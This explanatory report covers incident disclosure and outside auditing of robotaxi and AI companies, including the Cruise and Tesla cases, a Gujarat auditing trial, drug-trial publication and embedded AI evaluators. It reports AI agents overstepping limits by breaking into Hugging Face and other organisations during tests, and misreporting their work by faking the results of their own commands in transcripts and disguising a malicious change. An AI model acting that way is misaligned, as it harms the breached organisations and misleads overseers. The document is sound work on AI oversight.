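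Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and accepted responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with the finding on intent by its own law firm, Quinn Emanuel. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, and Quinn Emanuel had said that its review was not finished, so neither the charge nor the firm's report settles what Cruise's employees intended. The internal messages in the report are much stronger evidence than the firm's opinion about motives, because it published many of them and readers can judge them for themselves.

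Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the report, but the publication was only partly voluntary. Thirteen days before Cruise released it, a judge at the utilities commission had ordered the company to attach a copy to a settlement filing.

### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

NHTSA received the record in the Cruise case within a day, while the people who needed the record in the Benavides case, a lawsuit over a 2019 crash, waited five and a half years.

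On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026), killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

According to court records described by Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected, and a Tesla server confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard. About two months later, a Florida police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on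 the computer that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

When the families' lawyers asked for the snapshot, Tesla said it couldn't find the car's identifying numbers on its servers. It concluded that the car had never sent the data, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). In 2024 the lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a specialist who recovers data from damaged Teslas. That October he found the snapshot within minutes, and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

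It is still unclear what happened to Tesla's own copy of the data. One of its engineers testified that someone at the company had probably deleted it, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. He argued that Tesla had no reason to hide the snapshot because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. This argument has some force, but the data also showed the car detecting a pedestrian about 116 feet away and still planning a path through the parked truck beside the couple. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover that distance in about 1.3 seconds. An attentive driver might have seen the end of the road earlier than that, but a better system might have too. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld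 the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly.

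Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In their brief, the families argue that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness. On November 9, it was still urging the appeals court to throw out the award (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

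The case also matters for the collision count on Tesla's safety page, which relies on data that cars send automatically. In this crash the car transmitted its data successfully, but Tesla told a court that it had not. One mislaid record is not enough to estimate how many others are missing, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to check the count.

### Break-ins by AI models in 2026

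The table sets those two cases beside two in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When victims or authorities knew | When it became public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian | October 2, 2023 | October 3 | October 3 for city officials; NHTSA had the video that day | October 6 | A city politician, through Forbes |
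| Tesla's data on the Benavides crash | April 25, 2019 | Disputed; its server received the data that day | October 2024 | By April 2025 | The plaintiffs, in court |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | July 30, 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | By July 16 | July 16 | Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. Four days after that disclosure, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. It could not have disclosed their role before then. OpenAI published the report on August 26, 37 days after the discovery and on the same day as an outside investigation by METR.

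*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had reached real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly. The earliest faulty test was in April, between 91 and 120 days before the announcement. Without the date on which Anthropic noticed the problem, we can't tell how much of that time was late detection and how much was late disclosure. The announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and that news may have led Anthropic to go back through old test records. If so, most of the delay was in detection.

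System cards were a poor guide to these events. Anthropic published the card for Mythos 5 on June 9, after the faulty tests had begun but seven weeks before it disclosed the breaches. A customer deciding in June whether to give the model access to company systems could not have learned of the breaches from the card. Anthropic did include the incidents in its August risk report. A card describes a model as the developer understands it on release day, so it covers incidents discovered later only if the developer amends it, as OpenAI has done for other reasons with the card for GPT-6 Astra.

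### How the facts came out

Each route to the public depended on something that could easily have gone differently.

Hugging Face could give its own public account of the attack because it noticed the intrusion and has engineers who understand such attacks. The woman under the Cruise taxi could not tell reporters how far it had dragged her, and a small business might never notice that an AI agent had broken into its systems.

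Regulators depended on Cruise's evidence even when they found the omission themselves. NHTSA discovered what was missing from Cruise's report by watching a video the company had supplied. Sharing between agencies helped, since the DMV, which licensed Cruise, heard about the dragging from another government body rather than from the company. The press relied on a tip from a local politician.

Courts can force companies to release records that no regulator has asked for, but few cases get that far. Tesla had settled at least four similar cases before trial, and it offered Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon a confidential settlement, which they turned down. If they had accepted, the dispute over the snapshot might have stayed private. The specialist who recovered the data told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since restricted access, and that he could not extract such data after a similar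 crash today.

Companies can potentially disclose their own incidents fastest, because they usually hold the best evidence. They do sometimes come forward, as Anthropic did. In that case, though, three outside organisations might have worked out what had happened, so keeping quiet carried a risk.

### Why known cases cannot give a rate of concealment

All four cases are known because someone spoke about them. Incidents that companies hid successfully or that nobody noticed are missing, so it is impossible to calculate how often companies conceal accidents.

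Suppose two companies each have ten incidents in a year. The first company's incidents happen on public streets, and nine become known. The second company's happen inside customers' computer networks, and one becomes known. The public record would make the first company look nine times as bad. If the second company then searched its old records and published the other nine incidents, its safety would seem to have become much worse.

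The length of a delay is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It should be measured from when the company knew about the incident, but that date usually comes from the company. Cruise's date is firm because investigators had time-stamped messages. OpenAI's comes from its own report. For Tesla, it is unclear even what "knew" means, because the data was on a server while the people answering the court said they could not find it.

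## Experiments on what makes auditors and reports truthful

To learn what would make companies hide less, researchers need to compare two similar groups of companies that report under different rules, because a list of known incidents can't show this. Economists ran such a trial on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and medical researchers have compared what drug trials found with what journals published.

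### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure wastewater and chimney emissions, and report the readings. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three consecutive years, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

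Many auditors probably measured very little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, and the engineers found 59%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a false figure would pass without looking suspiciously low.

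The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put half of them under new rules:

- Each factory had to use an auditor that the researchers picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
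- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so more honest auditors joining the trial can't explain the drop.

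Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. For organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the limit is 30. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group inflate the estimate, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

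Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against factories at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against factories slightly above it. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour only where a factory expected serious punishment.

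Better auditing does not help with companies that skip the audit. About three in ten factories in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change that.

Because the factories got all the changes at once, Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. But honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory than making up the numbers, and the gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500, so auditors probably also feared that the re-checks would lose them future work.

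### What would work for AI and robots

When a robot maker chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat did. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central pool would remove that reason in any industry.

Re-checks would work best for things people can count. An engineer could compare the odometers of a random fifth of a robotaxi fleet with the mileage the operator reported, or a sample of clinic records with a warehouse's injury log. Such checks would help with two of the largest gaps in the evidence on Waymo and Amazon.

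AI test scores are harder to re-check than Gujarat's pollution readings because there is no agreed measure. In Gujarat, the law set the limits, and auditors and engineers used the same methods. A model's jailbreak score can fall from 90% to zero when only the scoring rule changes. Paying evaluators to match a second evaluator's score would therefore penalize honest differences unless both had agreed on the prompts, grader and settings beforehand.

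A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so the engineers could never measure exactly what the auditor had measured. A developer, however, can store an exact copy of an AI model, so an evaluator could test the same version months later, even if the product has changed since. Access is the larger obstacle, because companies commonly restrict it on grounds of trade secrecy, privacy and security, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process*.

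Random assignment also does less when there are few companies and few auditors. Gujarat's trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. If five companies built the most advanced AI models and four organisations could test them, each evaluator would expect to need access from every developer eventually, and might go easy on all of them no matter who paid the fee. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in a concentrated market may guard their reputations more carefully, but add that American experience shows this isn't enough without a regulator watching.

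### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in journals

An auditor can check the figures in a report but won't notice a missing result without knowing what the company measured. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows what drug companies measured because they must register every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug, describe its methods in advance, and later submit the results with the raw data.

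*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about those trials.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same 37) | 1 |
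| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles reported positive results for 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, and the article highlighted a different, favourable result. Nine of the 11 left out the failed measure.

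The drugs' average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, 32% larger than the 0.31 in the FDA's files. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone average 0.37, so missing trials account for a little more than half of the exaggeration, and the way articles reported the published trials accounts for the rest. The drugs still worked better than a placebo in the full record, so selective disclosure can exaggerate a real benefit as well as invent one.

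Publication has improved since, but not enough. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that articles on newer antidepressants agreed with the FDA for all 15 positive trials but only 7 of 15 negative ones.

Safety reports could borrow the idea of a complete list that someone outside the company holds. Federal crash reports already serve as one for Waymo, but outsiders have no such list of the tests an AI developer ran before releasing a model. The FDA's version would be hard to copy exactly because a drug trial is a large project with a clear start, whereas developers can run automated tests constantly while building a model. A register of every run would be too long to read. A list of the tests that inform the release decision would be shorter and more useful.

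Missing results are in one respect easier to interpret on a company's website than in a journal. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the negative trials or journals had rejected them. A safety dashboard has no outside editor, so the company chose to leave out any results that are missing.

### Naming the measure before the results

Even when every trial is listed, researchers can still emphasise whichever outcome looks best, such as blood pressure instead of deaths in a heart trial. Registration limits this by making them name their main measure publicly before they have results.

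Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main measure. All 25 later trials had been registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) showed a benefit.

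In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to call that their main measure, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

Registration exposes missing results because it tells readers which results to expect. If a robotaxi company announces in January that it will report injury crashes per million miles, but in December reports only airbag deployments, anyone can see that the injury figure is missing. Without the January announcement, the December report would look complete.

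The heart trials don't prove that registration caused the change. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative, that later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. The share using placebos was about the same in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

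Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials had mixed results. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) reported favourable results, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a study of new cancer drugs, found that registered trials favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones. One possible reason is that researchers registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

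Companies could register safety metrics without waiting for a regulator. Waymo has done part of this by publishing its human benchmark for fatal crashes before making the comparison. A full registration would also set the publication date and the method for counting miles in advance.

This is harder when products change. A heart drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a robotaxi's software is updated, and AI developers' tests become outdated, as OpenAI's old refusal test did. A register could let a company replace a measure only if it names the new one before seeing the results and reports both for a while. Readers could then tell whether the company dropped the old measure because it was outdated or because the results were embarrassing.

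### How readers respond to labels and figures

A truthful audit helps the public only if people notice it and use it well. Experiments on AI labels have had mixed results. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that trust seals on AI systems generally did not change how much participants trusted the systems, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification most, but had the most trouble understanding seals that showed it.

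Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, were more positive. After 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, they concluded that labels can effectively communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advisers, mentions a theory that might reconcile such findings. According to this theory, labels raise trust in systems that people doubt, but not in systems they already trust.

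More trust is good only if the product deserves it. OwnYourAI, a vendor, summarises research in which people lost more trust in an unreliable system if it had a certificate, because the certificate had raised their expectations. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that certifying a bad product can also damage the certificate's credibility.

A better test is whether information helps people choose. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, gave participants tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without any information, people used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were.

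When participants could see each system's accuracy, they handed over about as many decisions as before but chose better systems. The gain was enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Some participants in the market with the most poor systems also saw a data-quality score for each system. They avoided the poor systems but still handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with handing over everything.

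The result favours short reports with a figure readers can act on over system cards hundreds of pages long. But the researchers supplied accurate figures and decided which ones to show, whereas a company picks its own. None of these experiments tested how people judge a claim like Tesla's "seven times safer", or whether they would ask what the comparison was with. People may also read a crash rate more carefully than an accuracy score, because a wrong guess about a car is much more serious than one about a hotel review.

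## What outside evaluators of AI developers may see and publish

Factories in Gujarat had influence over their auditors because they paid them. Some organisations that examine AI developers refuse payment, but the developer still decides whom to admit, what they may see and which confidential facts they may publish. These terms became the subject of a public dispute in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

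### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the conditions of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On July 29 they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer, including how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

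The agreement left out several subjects that matter to the public. The researchers could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, but the researchers spent six days there over three visits because the first sets of records were incomplete. The main records were transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

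| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then 200 more | Too little time and too many gaps for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | The researchers found that most of the activity in the attack was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Nearly every agent that had used the shared message board |

The researchers could measure the gap because the agents had coordinated on a message board and OpenAI had supplied a copy. They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of the 15 to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. After the third visit, the researchers linked 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the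 new set, though less firmly in a few cases.

In other investigations too, an evaluator with a nearly complete list of events could sample it and count how many of the sampled events appear in the files the company selected. Here the list also came from OpenAI, which copied the board on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so they could have deleted messages. The researchers thought deletion unlikely but could not rule it out.

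The extra days changed what the report could include. The researchers learned only on their third visit that agents had faked the results of some of their own commands in the transcripts. They found at least 96 successful cases. They had asked for broader data on August 3, but OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting it would take substantial time. Nine days later, OpenAI offered them a fuller set.

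A remaining weakness was that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis because most transcripts were too long to read. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of use. The researchers found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's files. The researchers noticed no lies from Sol but doubted they would have caught any. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its agents' raw reasoning.

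### How OpenAI shaped the text

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It sent comments on August 2, 12, 20 and 24, and the researchers published on August 26. Their private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version.

OpenAI also commented on more than confidential information. In response, the researchers corrected the report and edited its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They wrote in a footnote that they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and redacting, but they stood by their conclusions.

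This admission is good evidence of candour, since it hurts METR and nobody else was likely to reveal it, but it doesn't show which sentences would have been harsher. The report still contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, including that about 700 agents joined the attack, so any softening probably affected the wording more than the facts. OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone to have this influence, because a nonprofit that refuses fees can still lose its access, and METR also worried that the public would lose future investigations.

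### September's promises and October's contracts

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went beyond individual models. Several companies gave METR access to their best internal models for the report. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts could go into the public report.

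Embedded evaluators, who get working access inside a company for a period, were supposed to have more freedom. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking much tighter control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. Another account suggested that Anthropic's position had shifted by October 8. Reuters also saw a contract between a developer and a testing firm that could bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

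Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

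Anthropic's answer confirms part of the story, because a company that can approve a report can also block it. Suppose a company commissions ten reports and approves the seven it likes. Every published report could be accurate, but readers would see a skewed record, like doctors who read only the published antidepressant trials. A right to redact secrets is less dangerous, since the rest of the report still comes out.

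The distinction matters for Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, Anthropic can veto Faculty's first report. Readers will also need to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic. Outsiders have already published work on Anthropic without being embedded in this way. In November, for example, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9.

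Evaluators need no permission to test models that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's studies of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. Testing downloadable models avoids the dispute over publication, but it can't show how a company trained a model or how its staff use it.

### The four agreements of November 16

OpenAI announced its first embedded programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different task. Three study alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and the safeguards against models that don't. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studies what happens inside a model as it works.

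| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to undermine their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is provisional | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
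| Staff contact | People OpenAI has approved in advance; others only with its involvement | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance |
| What OpenAI may keep out of the public report | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
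| Who pays | Unclear | Unclear | METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but companies supply access and computing | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards models for undermining their controls and one on testing, internal use and detection.

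METR will choose its own priorities within the training run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study will be less expansive than the one METR proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Because METR published its proposal, readers will be able to compare it with what OpenAI allowed. Mother Jones criticised the whole programme and disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

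*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the most complete terms. The six-week assessment starts in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can complain to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

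The most restrictive term is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will study at least one such model but cannot publicly discuss how the model performed. The same rule would have prevented METR and Redwood from publishing most of what they found about the Hugging Face attack, because 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI shared for their third visit came from an unreleased internal model.

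Goodfire's work is different because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but because it is a service to OpenAI, it can't substitute for an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

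OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety, which it had signed in September. Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of evaluators and that OpenAI admitted them when, in his view, nobody was forcing it to, but he concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, writing that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

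### Talking to employees

Conversations with a company's staff can reveal what they left out of its files. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

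In the Cruise case, investigators used time-stamped internal messages to work out when staff had learned about the dragging. An evaluator without access to such messages could establish what a model did but would struggle to find out what the company knew about it and when.

OpenAI also lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can't report the gap, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

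This rule is defensible because employees can be wrong about matters outside their own work, and a formal statement gives readers something they can hold the company to. But asking for confirmation may reveal to OpenAI what its staff have told evaluators, and employees who expect this may say less.

Before the announcement, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, and called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

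OpenAI responded to the complaints about access by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

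Neither side's public statements about access settle why the three lost their jobs. Korbak knew first-hand from his role how OpenAI treats evaluators, but as a dismissed employee he also has a grievance. The timing may make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

### The evaluators' own conditions

On September 18, two months before the agreements, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter listing five conditions that researchers thought an embedded evaluation needs. More than 200 researchers had signed it by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

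| Condition in the letter | How OpenAI's agreements compare |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control their reports, and accept no reward that depends on their findings | Partly met. Transluce controls its text apart from OpenAI's restrictions, and takes no payment |
| Companies admit several organisations with different expertise | Largely met, with four evaluators, though all work on closely related risks |
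| Evaluators can disclose methods, terms and findings, subject to brief and narrow redactions | Partly met. They can explain their terms, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Companies do not retaliate, and funding survives unwelcome findings | Not visible in the published terms |
| Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees | Not met |

The fourth condition may be the hardest to satisfy. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next one. METR and Redwood described the same pressure in their footnote.

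Three of Transluce's leaders signed the letter, and Transluce accepted weaker terms within two months. They signed as individuals, and Transluce presents the pilot as a first step, so they may not have changed their minds. But Transluce's acceptance shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has. A nonprofit that insisted on all five conditions would probably not have gained access, and OpenAI could have chosen a less demanding evaluator. Many of the signatories also have an interest in the outcome, because they work for organisations that would do the evaluating.

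At the end of September, Apollo Research published its own principles, which centre on testing specific claims and publishing the results. In a related post, it listed four claims about scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, and argued that evaluators need persistent, deep access to check them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this plan by testing four claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their controls during internal use. But the pilot is limited and lasts only four months, so it does not give Apollo persistent access, and a model could pass the tests in spring and change in its next round of training.

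### Four levels of assurance

Readers need some way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

- Level 1 was the best existing practice when they wrote. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for advanced AI in general.
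- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The METR and Redwood investigation was at the upper end of level 1. Its random sampling of messages made it less reliant on OpenAI's choice of transcripts, which is a step towards level 2. But the researchers still depended on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, and they covered one incident instead of the company's wider practices.

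Apollo's pilot comes closest to level 2 among the November agreements because it follows models through training, testing and internal use, but it falls short because OpenAI selects the material and the employees. Transluce's review of one group of tests and METR's study of one training run fit level 1. Goodfire's work belongs on the scale only if it checks claims for outsiders. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty can't be placed until its terms are public.

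Even together, the four agreements don't reach level 2. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. OpenAI's first phase deals mainly with unintended behaviour. A developer could pass all of these assessments and still have poor protection against theft.

The scale's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit from more demand for audits. The scale is still useful because it separates how long evaluators spend in the building from how much they can verify there, a distinction that the word "embedded" blurs.

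### Commissioned reviews of robotaxi companies

Robotaxi companies have also paid for or invited outside reviews, and the choice of subject has mattered as much as the reviewer's independence. The audit of Waymo's remote staff covered something passengers have good reason to care about, but it did not cover the mileage behind the company's 82% figure. Auditing the odometers would require access to far fewer company secrets than studying an AI training run.

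Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose lawyers interviewed 88 people and read the company's internal messages. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood, who were unpaid, spoke in some depth with nine researchers. The law firm therefore saw far more of how the company behaved than METR and Redwood did, probably in part because Cruise was preparing for regulators who could demand answers anyway.

Cruise also had more control than OpenAI over whether the findings were published. It published its law firm's report only after a judge had ordered it to file a copy, while METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI from the start that they would publish. A narrower investigation with a firm right to publish can be more useful to outside readers than a thorough one that the company may keep private.

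Quinn Emanuel could compare Cruise's conduct with laws and reporting rules, but no accepted rule defines how many faked transcripts or failed monitors make an AI developer unsafe. Evaluators therefore have to say what they consider a good result. Apollo used claims that its tests could prove false, which is a reasonable substitute for such a rule.

### The trade-secret argument

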